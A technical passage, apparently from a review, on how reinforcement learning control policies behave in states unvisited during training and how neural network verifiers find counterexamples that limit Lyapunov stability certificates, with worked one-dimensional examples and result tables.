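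The right-hand column shows a drawback of wide starts. Walker2D's return was 2,459 when both training and testing used the standard pose. When both used the same wider range of starts, the return fell to 1,793 at κ = 0.5 and 585 at κ = 1. Part of this drop must come from the tests, since a robot that starts with its limbs tangled loses time getting up or never gets up. Part may come from learning, since Reda and colleagues argue that scattered starts give the algorithm experience from disconnected parts of the state space, which makes early learning harder. Their learning curves do rise more slowly with wider starts for most robots. The figures don't separate the two causes or show whether a policy trained from wide starts walks worse from the standard pose.

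### Editing the state of a game

In Witty and colleagues' terms, the states in relay evaluation are off-policy rather than unreachable, because the test agent doesn't visit them but other policies do from the same starting states. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) also separates reachable from unreachable states and treats the latter as the harder problem.

Witty and colleagues tested both kinds of state in Amidar, a maze game in which the player scores by covering line segments while avoiding five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from the screen image and takes the action with the highest estimate. They took off-policy states from games played by four people and from the middle of other agents' games, which is an early form of relay evaluation. They also produced off-policy states by forcing the agent to take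 10 or 20 random actions. For unreachable states, they wrote a version of the game that let them edit the game state directly, for instance by removing an enemy or moving the player's starting point.

Small changes to the starting state greatly reduced the agent's performance. In one example, filling in a single line segment before the game began put the agent slightly closer to completing the level, but its score fell by an order of magnitude. With several segments filled in, or with the player starting elsewhere, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment.

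Agents trained under these two changes scored 77 and 90 percent of the normal score, so the edited games remained quite playable. Even an agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14 percent, so a low score in that condition doesn't necessarily mean that the original agent generalized badly.

The network's value estimates were wrong as well as its actions. In ordinary play the errors were small and could be positive or negative, but in off-policy and unreachable states the network always overestimated its future score. Lan and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in SAC's critic. In Humanoid, its estimates averaged 590 in an agent's own states, 305 in other SAC agents' states where the agent then stayed up, and 103 in those where it fell. The two results are compatible because a lower estimate can still be too high.

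Overestimated returns are a problem for stability certificates because V is often built from the value function. Overestimating the return means underestimating the cost, so V would be too small in some of the states where the policy fails, and its sublevel sets could include states they should exclude.

*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) tested agents that had to walk to a goal square in a small grid. The test goals were on squares that had never held a goal in training, so the agents could not have reached any of the test states during training. Agents that used Q-learning completed 5 to 9 percent of the test games. Agents that learned by policy gradient and sampled their actions from the learned probabilities completed 18 to 28 percent.

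Charniak then redrew the grid with the agent always at its center. After training on eight different games, the policy gradient agents completed 93 percent of the test games, up from 24 percent. They completed at least 89 percent, even after training on a single game, when the grid's rotations and mirror images were also built into the network. The change resembles giving a pendulum policy the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, because a new situation then gives the network inputs like those in its training. This works only where the designer knows a symmetry of the system, and the pendulum has no symmetry that turns high speeds into low ones.

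When the Q-learning agents failed, they had nearly always got stuck in a loop. On one square the preferred action was up, and on the square above it was down, so the agent moved between the two until time ran out. Charniak points out that this can happen because the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, whereas an agent with some randomness eventually leaves the loop. Control policies usually run without randomness after training, so they can't leave a loop this way.

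### Disagreement between policies with the same training

Networks A, B and C in the one-dimensional example had identical outputs on the training interval and different outputs beyond it. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in agents trained in the ordinary way. They trained CartPole agents that differed only in their random seed and kept 16 that earned high rewards. In training, the cart started near the center of a platform that ran from −2.4 to 2.4. In the test, the platform was much longer and lay elsewhere in the range from −10 to 10, and the cart started at its center. Over 20,000 test episodes, 11 of the 16 agents earned low or mediocre rewards.

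This test isolates the effect of unfamiliar states well because the physics of a cart and pole doesn't depend on the cart's position, so the action that balances the pole at position 0 also balances it at position 8. Apart from the platform's edges, the only change was an unfamiliar value in one of the network's four inputs. A low reward doesn't always mean the agent dropped the pole, though, because it could have steered back towards its old center and run off the shifted platform.

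The second task used Aurora, a controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. Training began at sending rates of up to 1.5 times the link's capacity, and testing at up to eight times. Nine of 16 agents failed. In the third task, Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When tested with a longer track, a higher goal and a fast start in the wrong direction, only four of 16 agents failed. An extended version of the paper, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), describes the Mountain Car experiment in full. In all three tasks, some agents with the same training succeeded under the new conditions, so those conditions were manageable.

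Amir and colleagues also measured how far the agents' outputs differ. For two policies π₁ and π₂ and a set of inputs Ψ, their measure is in essence

D(π₁, π₂) = max |π₁(x) − π₂(x)| over all x in Ψ.

They find this maximum by bisection. A verifier checks whether any input in Ψ makes the outputs differ by at least α. If such an input exists, they raise α, and otherwise they lower it. An agent's disagreement score is its average D with the other agents. They discard the quarter of the agents with the highest scores, recompute the scores, and repeat until the remaining agents have similar scores.

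This procedure relies on the idea that good decisions resemble each other while bad ones differ in many ways. In each of the three tasks, it removed every agent that did badly, leaving three in CartPole, five in Mountain Car and three in Aurora. It also removed good agents, including seven of the twelve in Mountain Car.

Searching for the maximum by following gradients is faster than using a verifier, but it often gave much smaller values of D. In most cases the procedure then kept agents that generalized badly. The largest disagreements evidently occur where a local search can miss them.

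The one-dimensional example shows that agreement between networks is limited evidence that they extrapolate well. For states between −4 and 4, D is 1 for networks A and B, 4 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. The scores are 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 3.5 for C. The procedure would correctly discard C first, but it would rank B ahead of A, even though A's region of attraction is twice as large. If most networks in a group extrapolate in the same wrong way, one that extrapolates correctly will look like an outlier.

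### Bodies that are hard to knock over

Ant is the exception in relay evaluation. Across all pairings of algorithms, Ant agents failed on only 2 to 10 percent of other agents' states, compared with about 1 percent for the agents that produced those states. In the experiments on starting poses, HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot with a long horizontal body) lost nothing from narrow training. Its return at κ = 1 was 2,118, slightly more than the 2,002 it reached with matched training. Both figures are below its return of 2,808 from the standard pose, so unusual poses do reduce its return, but wider training did not help.

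Lan and colleagues note that Ant's four legs make it hard to tip over. Reda and colleagues observed that Ant and HalfCheetah learned about equally well from narrow and wide ranges of starting states, and they attribute this to the robots' natural static stability. These robots soon settle on the ground in much the same position when dropped in almost any pose, so physics helps move them from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one.

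This explanation fits HalfCheetah better than Ant. At κ = 1, narrow training cut the return of Ant policies almost in half, from 3,139 for matched policies to 1,647. The low failure rate in relay evaluation doesn't contradict this, because an Ant can walk badly without falling. Relay evaluation counted falls from states in the middle of good runs, while Reda and colleagues measured returns from arbitrary poses.

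The one-dimensional example shows the effect of natural stability. If we replace x' = 1.5x + u with x' = 0.5x + u, the state halves at every step without control. With the same three networks, A and B now converge from every state. Network C, which previously converged only from states between −4/3 and 4/3, now converges from all states between −4 and 4. From any start above 4, the state no longer diverges, but C's bad extrapolation makes it settle permanently at the wrong state, 4, where C applies a control of 2 and the next state is again 0.5 · 4 + 2 = 4.

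An upright pendulum is not naturally stable, because gravity pulls it further from equilibrium at every step unless the policy acts correctly. In this respect it is more like Walker2D or Humanoid than Ant, so the favorable results apply least to the balancing tasks that stability certificates usually address.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) found a similar difference between robots for recovery policies, which take over from a learning policy that is about to fail. The recovery policies for HalfCheetah and for Go1, a four-legged robot, stabilized the robot with high probability from randomized starts. In Walker2D, a recovery policy's success rate from states handed to it by a failing policy predicted how well it would do when it took over, but its training return did not.

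Some policies generalize well for reasons other than a stable body. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports nearly perfect general policies in six of ten planning domains, which are puzzle-like problems with exact rules. It attributes the weaker results in three of the other four to structural causes, such as relationships that the network could not express. Planning domains have discrete states, so these results are weak evidence about how policies extrapolate a torque to higher speeds, but they do show that reinforcement learning doesn't always just memorize its training runs.

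Reinforcement learning can also do better than other training methods. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) studied robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, and compared reinforcement learning with imitation of recorded demonstrations. After a failed grasp, or when someone moved the object partway through, the policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusted, while the one trained by imitation continued as before. The paper attributes this difference to coverage, because trial and error had taken the robot's gripper through a much wider range of positions than the demonstrations had. In this comparison, reinforcement learning left smaller exploration gaps than imitation, and its advantage appeared where its training data was broader.

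### Falls, returns and convergence

The walking tasks have no equilibrium to return to, because their reward favors running forward and a good run is a repeating cycle of steps. A failure rate in these tasks therefore doesn't measure how much of the recoverable set lies outside a region of attraction.

Suppose a policy has to bring a robot to a standing position and keep it there. If the robot falls from a recoverable state and stays down, that state is outside the region of attraction. But staying up for 500 steps doesn't show that the starting state is inside the region, because the robot may still be swaying, drifting or standing in the wrong posture. Network C on the stable system would pass any test of this kind because its state never exceeds its starting value, but that state may never approach zero.

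Returns are an even weaker guide. A policy that converges slowly or with great effort gets a lower return than one that converges fast, even when both have the same region of attraction. A policy that doesn't converge can also be optimal for discounted return. HalfCheetah's good scores from unusual poses show that, on average, it soon runs well again. Lan and colleagues left HalfCheetah out of their study because its simulator does not stop a run after a fall, so there is no standard way to define failure.

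Final positions are more relevant to a stability certificate than a failure rate for walking robots, which can only suggest that a policy misses its target. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) lists where a simulated quadcopter ended up under a controller trained by policy gradient. When it started from states used in training, it finished at a height of 1.00, almost at rest. In three runs from other starting states, it finished at heights of 0.91, 0.51 and 0.85 and was still moving each time, in the last case downward at a speed of 2.93. The runs were of limited length, so the quadcopter might have recovered later, but they show the policy missing its target from unfamiliar starts.

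The loops in Charniak's grid are conclusive, since an agent that returns to an earlier square will repeat the same moves forever. They also rule out every possible certificate, because V would have to fall at each step around the loop yet have the same value when the agent returns to the same state. A pendulum policy that swings back and forth without settling would rule out any V for the same reason.

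All the rates in these experiments are averages over states the experimenters chose. SAC agents in Ant failed on 2.7 percent of the states visited by other SAC agents. That is a good result for a benchmark, but a stability certificate would be false if its region contained even one such failure.

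## How does a verifier turn an exploration gap into a counterexample?

A verifier searches for states that make a certificate false. It needs formulas for the dynamics f, the policy π and the candidate function V, plus a box of states to search. Because it doesn't need episodes, the start ranges and termination rules that limited the training data don't limit its search. It can compute a CartPole policy's output at 13 degrees as easily as at 2.

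### The condition at each state

The sublevel set that a certificate covers usually has a curved boundary, but many verifiers accept only boxes, including α,β-CROWN, the one that Yang and colleagues use. They therefore restate the claim so that it applies to every state x in the region of interest B:

either V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A state in the box B where V is at least ρ passes automatically, because the certificate doesn't cover it. From any other state in B, V must fall by the required fraction and the next state must be in B. A state that fails either condition is a counterexample. The two conditions are the assumptions of the earlier invariance argument, so if every state in B passes, the part of B where V is below ρ is certified.

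In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.5x + u, Network C trained only on states in [−1, 1], and it moves any state x between 1 and 4 to 2.5x − 2. Suppose the verifier uses V = x², κ = 0.01, B = [−5, 5] and ρ = 4. At x = 1.5, V is 2.25, which is below ρ, so the decrease condition applies. The next state is 1.75, where V is 3.06. Because V rises, x = 1.5 is a counterexample, 0.5 away from the nearest state in the training data. Network A moves 1.5 to 0.75, which lowers V, so it passes at this state.

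### Proving the condition for a whole box

To prove the condition for a box, the verifier computes bounds that hold for every state in it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how this works for control problems in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier breaks V(f(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)V(x) into elementary operations, such as multiplication by a weight, a relu unit or the sine in the pendulum's dynamics. For each operation, it chooses one linear function that stays below the output and one that stays above it for all inputs the box allows. It then substitutes these functions into each other, from the final output back to the state, to get a linear bound on the whole expression. The bound's largest value over the box is at a corner.

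The bounds lose precision at a ReLU unit when its input z can be either negative or positive in the box. If z is always positive or always negative there, the unit is linear and the bound is exact. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (h, h), and the lower bound can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1.

The box [0.9, 1.1] straddles the edge of network C's training interval. The input of relu(x − 1) ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5(x − 1) + 0.05. The control, −x + 2·relu(x − 1), then lies between −x and −0.9. Adding 1.5x puts the next state between 0.5x and 1.5x − 0.9, so it lies between 0.45 and 0.75 across the box. V(x') is therefore at most 0.5625, while 0.99·V(x) is at least 0.8019, so every state in the box passes, including those never visited during training.

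A simpler method passes ranges of numbers forward through the same steps. With this method, 1.5x is at most 1.65, −x is at most −0.9 and the relu term is at most 0.2, so x' is at most 0.95. The resulting upper bound on V(x') is 0.9025, which is too high to prove anything. The bound is this high because the method uses x = 1.1 in one term and x = 0.9 in another, although x must have the same value in both. The linear bounds take this into account.

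If the bounds are inconclusive for a box, the verifier splits it and checks each part again, which is called branch and bound. The linear bounds are closer to the true function on smaller boxes. After splitting [0.9, 1.1] at 1, even the simpler method can verify both halves. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can split a box along its longest side or along the side where the linear bound varies most.

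Bound propagation never certifies a box that contains a violation, because the bounds hold for every state in the box. To find the violation, the verifier also evaluates individual states inside undecided boxes. A run can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither.

It is hard to prove that V decreases near the equilibrium, even under a good policy. Network C halves the state there, so V falls by 75 percent per step. But if the program bounds V(x') and V(x) separately on a box from 0 to a, its upper bound on V(x') is 0.25a² and its lower bound on V(x) is 0, so the box stays undecided however small a is. Yang and colleagues adjust the splitting rule so that boxes tend to divide at the equilibrium. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) leave out a small neighbourhood of the origin and prove that trajectories reach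 it and remain close. Undecided boxes around the equilibrium are therefore not evidence of an exploration gap, especially since most training data usually comes from there.

### Finding the largest ρ

The verifier tests one value of ρ at a time, which either passes or fails. Lowering ρ only exempts more states, so if one value passes, every smaller value passes too. Yang and colleagues therefore find the largest certifiable ρ by bisection. They start from an estimate, multiply or divide it by a fixed factor until one value passes and another fails, and then repeatedly test the midpoint. The first steps for network C, starting from ρ = 4 with a factor of 2, are as follows.

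| ρ tried | States to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 to 2 | fails, for example at 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.414 to 1.414 | fails, for example at 1.4 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | passes |
| 1.5 | −1.225 to 1.225 | passes |
| 1.75 | −1.323 to 1.323 | passes |
| 1.875 | −1.369 to 1.369 | fails, for example at 1.36 |

The search ends near ρ = 1.766, or states up to 1.329 in size. At that limit, the next state, 2.5x − 2, equals √0.99 times x, so V falls by exactly 1 percent. The same calculation for the other two networks uses their next states beyond the training interval, which are 1.5x − 1 for B and 1.5x − 2 for A from x = 2 onwards.

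| Network | Largest ρ | Certified up to | Converges up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.684 | 3.960 | 4 |
| B | 3.921 | 1.980 | 2 |
| C | 1.766 | 1.329 | 1.333 |

In each case the certified region covers at least 99 percent of the region of attraction, and a smaller κ would certify most of the rest. Using the simple function V = x² therefore leaves very little of the region of attraction uncertified here. The certified regions differ in size by a factor of three because the policies extrapolate differently.

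Bisection repeats the whole verification for each new ρ. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adjusting ρ during a single run. When the program finds a counterexample in one of the worst undecided boxes, it lowers ρ to just below the value of V at that state. Boxes that have already passed remain valid, because a lower ρ only weakens the condition. For network C, finding a counterexample at 1.5 would immediately lower ρ from 4 to just under 2.25.

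Bisection also counts a timeout as a failure, so loose bounds or a short time limit can make the final ρ too low, even if no counterexample exists above it.

### Searching for the worst violation

Finding a counterexample in a box can be faster than proving that the box has none. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from many states in the box, computes how the violation V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x) changes with x, and moves each state in the direction that increases it. If a step would take a state outside the box, the program moves it back to the edge. Any state it finds with a positive violation and V below ρ is a genuine counterexample, because the program has evaluated the condition there directly.

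A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, because it can climb from each starting state to a local peak and stop there. Network C has such a peak at x = 0. Inside the training interval the violation is −0.74x², so a search that starts from any visited state, including those in stored training data, climbs to x = 0 and finds no counterexample. Where |x| > 1, the violation increases outwards, and the search soon reaches states where V rises. On B = [−5, 5], four fifths of uniformly random starts lie outside the training interval and would find the failure.

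Branch and bound and gradient search both reach states that the policy never visited in training. Branch and bound must check every part of the box, including the gap, before it can finish. Gradient search moves in whatever direction increases the violation. Neither method uses the visitation distribution, so both treat a state with zero probability in training the same as any other state in the box.

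In practice, programs combine the two. The pipeline in the tutorial by Li and colleagues starts with a gradient search, which can end the run within seconds if the certificate is false. It then makes a single pass of bound propagation over the whole box, and starts branch and bound only if that pass is inconclusive. When Wu and colleagues jointly trained a policy and V for the pendulum, training took about 8 seconds on average with gradient search and over 300 seconds when their exact verifier supplied every counterexample.

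### Gaps outside the certified region

Earlier formulations required V to decrease throughout the box, including at states where V is at least ρ, except in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They then certified a sublevel set that fitted inside the box. A gap anywhere in the box could therefore block the certificate, even if it lay outside the region to be certified.

On [−5, 5], all three networks fail this older requirement for every possible V. Network C maps 4/3 to itself, so V cannot decrease there. Network A also maps 4 to itself, although its region of attraction is as large as the actuator allows. The older method can still certify network C if the user shrinks the box to [−1.3, 1.3], but the user must then guess the region of attraction before verifying it. With the exemption, the box can stay at [−5, 5], and bad actions at states beyond 1.329 do not affect the proof for smaller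 states.

Yang and colleagues tested the new condition on policies and functions V that they had trained with Wu and colleagues' code. The certified region grew for both the pendulum and a path-following vehicle. Neither the policy nor V had changed, so the gain came entirely from the method of proof.

The difference was greater for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its state has six components, and the box allowed tilts of up to 90 degrees. Under the older condition, Yang and colleagues found that gradient search could always produce counterexamples during training, so verification was impossible. They explain that this condition requires the whole box to lie inside the region of attraction, which may not be true of a large six-dimensional box. With the exemption, they trained a controller that the verifier certified in 1.1 hours.

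This result concerns the condition more than exploration. The quadrotor's counterexamples did not come from a narrow start distribution, because its neural network controller was trained jointly with V on states from across the box, not by reinforcement learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would face the same difficulty under the older condition, in addition to any exploration gaps.

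### What verifiers can handle

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes for a pendulum, 64 for the planar quadrotor and 4,096 for a quadrotor in three dimensions with 12 state variables. Verifiers avoid many of these splits, but published running times still rise steeply.

| Work | System | State variables | What the verifier proved | Time |
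|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | convergence | 33 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | convergence | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | convergence | 8.9 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum | 2 | convergence to a small set | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole | 4 | convergence to a small set | 21 hours |
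| Li and colleagues (2025) | Planar quadrotor | 6 | trajectories stay in a set | 58 hours |

The two groups' times are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues (2025) treat time as continuous, so their condition multiplies the derivative of V by the dynamics, and linear functions bound such products poorly. They also aim for much larger regions. For their six-dimensional systems, they base the claim that trajectories converge on a gradient search that found no violation, and for their 12-dimensional quadrotor, they base it on simulation alone.

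Newer work tries to tighten the bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) limits how sharply its networks can bend, which gives the verifier bounds on second and third derivatives. It applies the method to six systems, including a cart and pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) refines the bounds on the dynamics and the splits inside the controller network together, and reports significant improvements over earlier solvers. It still considers scalability the central obstacle, because current solvers cannot handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

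Most of these verified controllers were also designed or trained to be easier to verify, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning policy. Yang and colleagues, for example, used only two hidden layers of eight units for the quadrotor's controller and penalized large weights. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained two policies to steer a simulated vehicle to a goal, with different weights on a penalty for loose bounds. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but a fast verifier obtained much tighter bounds for the policy with the stronger penalty. A frozen reinforcement learning policy, trained with no such penalty, may be hard to verify even where it acts well.

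A verifier can also leave states unchecked. Yang and colleagues found an error in Wu and colleagues' original code that affected a six-dimensional model of a drone. The code skipped every state where any of the six variables was below 0.1 in magnitude, when it should have skipped only states where all six were. On a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, this leaves 47 percent of the volume unchecked. The corrected code could not complete training on that system.

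### Tracing a counterexample to its cause

If a verifier rejects a certificate for a trained policy but returns only undecided boxes, it has not yet found a counterexample, and the first remedy is to tighten the bounds or split the boxes further. In an obstacle-avoidance example from Chaudhury and colleagues, all sampled trajectories of the vehicle missed the obstacles, but the proof failed because the computed bounds on the vehicle's position overlapped an obstacle.

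Any state the verifier returns is worth rechecking with the exact dynamics. Wu and colleagues replace the dynamics with linear bounds before searching, so their verifier can return states that violate the condition only under this approximation. When that happens, they split the box and search again.

A genuine counterexample can have any of several causes. The table shows three counterexamples for network C, with ρ raised to 25 so that the claimed region is the whole interior of [−5, 5].

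| State | V now and at the next step | Network C from there | Network A from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.331 | 1.772, then 1.762 | converges | converges |
| 1.5 | 2.25, then 3.06 | diverges | converges |
| 4.5 | 20.25, then 76.56 | diverges | diverges |

Simulating from the counterexample separates the first row from the others. From 1.331, the next state is 1.3275, which is inside the region already certified for network C, so this one step proves convergence. V falls by about 0.5 percent at 1.331, but κ sets the required decrease at 1 percent. The network's poor extrapolation only slows convergence here, and the state would meet the requirement with a smaller κ. A finite simulation is weaker evidence of convergence when there is no certified region for the trajectory to enter.

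If the trajectory converges but V rises along it, the next step is to try another V with the policy held fixed. Li and colleagues saw this with their 12-dimensional quadrotor. More than a million sampled trajectories converged, but a longer gradient search could often still find violations. Similarly, after the first stage of training for their cart and pole and their planar quadrotor, every run passed the trajectory test and none passed the gradient search. The second stage changed both the controller and V, so it does not show that V alone caused the violations. If a new V does certify the same policy, any exploration gap at the old counterexample was harmless.

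If the trajectory diverges, a second controller can show whether the state is recoverable. Network A succeeds from 1.5, so network C's action there caused the divergence. From 4.5, even the full control of −2 lets the state grow to 4.75, and no policy could do better. The only remedies are to leave that state out of the certified region or use a stronger motor. In a larger system, the failure of one alternative controller would not prove that the state is unrecoverable, since another might succeed.

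Distance to the training data comes last because it can mislead on its own. All three states in the table lie outside the visited set, but 1.5 is the only one where the gap causes a failure that better training could have prevented. Measuring distance also requires choosing a scale, since angle and angular velocity have different units. Disagreement between policies trained with different random seeds is another sign of a gap. At 1.5 the three networks apply controls of −1.5, −1 and −0.5, while at 0.5 all three apply −0.5.

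A counterexample in the middle of the training data suggests a cause other than an exploration gap, such as an unfinished training run or a reward that doesn't favor stability. With the heavily discounted cost for x' = 2x + u, for example, the verifier would find counterexamples throughout the visited set, and more exploration would not remove them.

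## How much can one badly handled state shrink the certified region?

Every state in a certified sublevel set, where V is below ρ, must satisfy the decrease condition, so a genuine counterexample x_c limits ρ to at most V(x_c). This bound excludes every state where V is at least V(x_c), on every side of the equilibrium, including states that the policy handles well.

### From a cap on ρ to a loss of volume

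A quadratic V has the form xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. Its sublevel sets are ellipsoids that differ only in size. Multiplying ρ by s stretches the ellipsoid by a factor of √s in each of its n directions, so its volume is proportional to ρ^(n/2). If a bad state lies halfway between the equilibrium and the edge of the ellipsoid that the verifier could otherwise certify, ρ falls to a quarter of its original value. The table shows how much of the volume remains.

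| Position of the bad state, as a fraction of the way to the edge | 2 state variables | 6 state variables | 12 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

The value of V at the bad state caps ρ, and the state's distance from the equilibrium can be a poor predictor of that value. For V = x₁² + 4x₂², a bad state at (1, 0) caps ρ at 1, and one at (0, 1) caps it at 4. Both are at distance 1 from the equilibrium, but the first leaves a certified area only a quarter as large as the second does.

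Losses as large as those in the last column of the table are unusual, because few states in a 12-dimensional ellipsoid are that close to the center. A state picked uniformly at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of lying within half the radius. In any dimension, one bad state picked this way leaves half of the volume on average, and K of them leave 1/(K + 1). Exploration gaps are not uniformly random, though, because training data usually clusters around the equilibrium. The gaps therefore tend to lie further out and remove less volume than this average.

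Large volume ratios between published regions also need converting to ratios of width. In their 2025 work on Zubov sampling, Li and colleagues report a region for the planar quadrotor over 150,000 times larger than those from earlier methods. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction would be that much larger by volume. The larger region also has no formal proof.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) states the rule differently. It starts from a verified region where V decreases at every step, computes a critical level c\*, and certifies any sublevel set below that level. These sets all lie inside the verified region, so a counterexample that shrinks the region can also lower c\*.

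### Two pockets with the same certificate

The cap doesn't account for the size of a bad patch or what happens to the system afterwards. The point in the plane from Yang and colleagues' example shows how much this matters. It moves by x' = x + 0.1u, and under the policy u = −x it covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the origin at each step. If V is the squared distance from the origin, a verifier can certify the whole disc of radius 2.

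Now suppose the policy acts badly in a small pocket, a disc of radius 0.1 around the state (1, 0). The pocket covers a quarter of one percent of the large disc. (The policy here changes abruptly at the pocket's edge, while a real network would change over a narrow band.) Two kinds of bad action give very different results:

- **Trapping.** The policy applies no control in the pocket, so a state that enters stays there forever.
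- **Deflecting.** The policy applies u = (0, 3) in the pocket, which moves the state sideways by 0.3. The state is then outside the pocket and runs straight to the origin.

V does not decrease anywhere in either pocket. Its lowest value in each pocket is 0.81, at (0.9, 0), so in both cases this V certifies only a disc of radius 0.9.

| Pocket | States in the large disc that never converge | Share of the disc certified with V = squared distance |
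|---|---|---|
| Trapping | at most 2.5% | 20% |
| Deflecting | none | 20% |

The 2.5 percent consists of the trapping pocket and the states whose trajectories enter it. Trajectories run straight towards the origin, so these states lie in an 11.5-degree wedge behind the pocket. The true loss is slightly smaller because some trajectories near the edge of the wedge step over the pocket.

No choice of V can certify the states upstream of a trapping pocket. Once a trajectory reaches the pocket, it continues as if it had started there, so it never converges. A certified set is also invariant, so if it contained an upstream state, it would have to contain the pocket too. The boundary of a sublevel set can therefore bend around the pocket and run along both sides of the wedge, but it cannot close behind the wedge to include the states there.

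In discrete time, the excluded states can also form separate holes. If the trapping pocket has a radius of only 0.04, each step from just behind it is longer than the pocket is wide, and most trajectories jump over it. The states whose trajectories land in the pocket form six larger copies of it, in a row between it and the edge of the disc. Together with the pocket, these copies cover 0.6 percent of the disc, and every state between them converges.

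In other systems, the upstream states can make up most of the region. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing up through a fairly narrow range of angles and speeds, so a trapping pocket on that route would stop nearly every trajectory that starts at the bottom. Almost every training episode passes through such a route, so a gap there is unlikely. Gaps are more likely in places that few trajectories pass through, where the upstream set is small and most of the lost volume comes from the choice of V.

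Further simulation can distinguish the two kinds of pocket, as with network C's counterexamples. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, do this for policies on a grid. They simulate from many random starts, record where the trajectories end, and treat any cluster away from the goal as a suspected trap. They then start new simulations in each cluster and count how many reach the goal. If all of them do, the cluster was only a slow stretch. The paper reports serious flaws in policies that looked successful by reward alone.

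### What a better V can recover

The deflecting pocket shrinks the certified area by 80 percent even though every state converges, so another V should be able to recover nearly all of the lost area. One candidate is W(x), the sum of the squared distances from the origin at the current step and all future steps. It falls by exactly |x|² at each step, because moving one step forward removes the first term of the sum.

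Away from the pocket, the squared distance shrinks by 19 percent per step, so W(x) = |x|²/0.19, or about 5.26|x|². At the center of the deflecting pocket, the squared distance rises from 1 to 1.09 in one step, which gives W = 1 + 5.26 · 1.09 = 6.74. W is 5.74 at the next state, so it decreases on this step, although the old V increased. The largest sublevel set of W within the disc extends to radius 2 in most directions and to at least 1.9 behind the pocket.

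For the trapping pocket, W is infinite in the pocket and at the states that end up there, and equals 5.26|x|² everywhere else, so its sublevel sets exclude exactly the states that never converge. A better V can therefore recover all the states lost because V rises temporarily, but none of the states that end up trapped.

The partial converse theorem of Bof and colleagues uses a finite version of this sum. Zubov's theorem, which Li and colleagues use, makes a stronger statement for continuous time. Suppose a function W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set A, approaches 1 at the edge of A, and satisfies

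∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where f(x) is the closed loop's velocity at x and Ψ is positive except at the equilibrium. Then A is exactly the region of attraction. One such function squeezes an integral of the distance along the whole future trajectory into the range from 0 to 1. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. Raising ρ towards 1 therefore fills the entire region of attraction.

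These theorems guarantee that a suitable function exists under their assumptions, but not that a small network can represent it or that a verifier can bound it. Richards and colleagues tried to approach it in practice, with the policy held fixed. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Certify the largest sublevel set of the current neural V.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger sublevel set and simulate them forward for a fixed number of steps.
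3. Label a state safe if it ends up in the certified set, and unsafe otherwise.
4. Retrain V so that its values separate the safe states from the unsafe ones, with a penalty wherever V rises at a safe state.

The simulation in step 2 would treat the two pockets correctly, counting trapped states as unsafe and states from the deflecting pocket as safe because they reach the certified set. Training then reshapes V to include those safe states. In step 1, the method checks V on a grid and requires it to decrease by a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points.

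On the torque-limited pendulum, the certified set grew unevenly over 18 rounds until it covered nearly all of the true region. The paper does not guarantee that the set will reach the full region, because training can get stuck. The experiment provides little evidence about exploration gaps, because its linear policy was not trained with reinforcement learning.

The form of V can limit this reshaping. A quadratic V has the same value at x and −x, so a bad state on one side also removes the matching state on the other side from the certified region. This makes a quadratic V a poor fit for a lopsided policy. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a cart-and-pole controller that was slow to restore the pendulum after a clockwise tap but recovered much faster from taps in the other direction.

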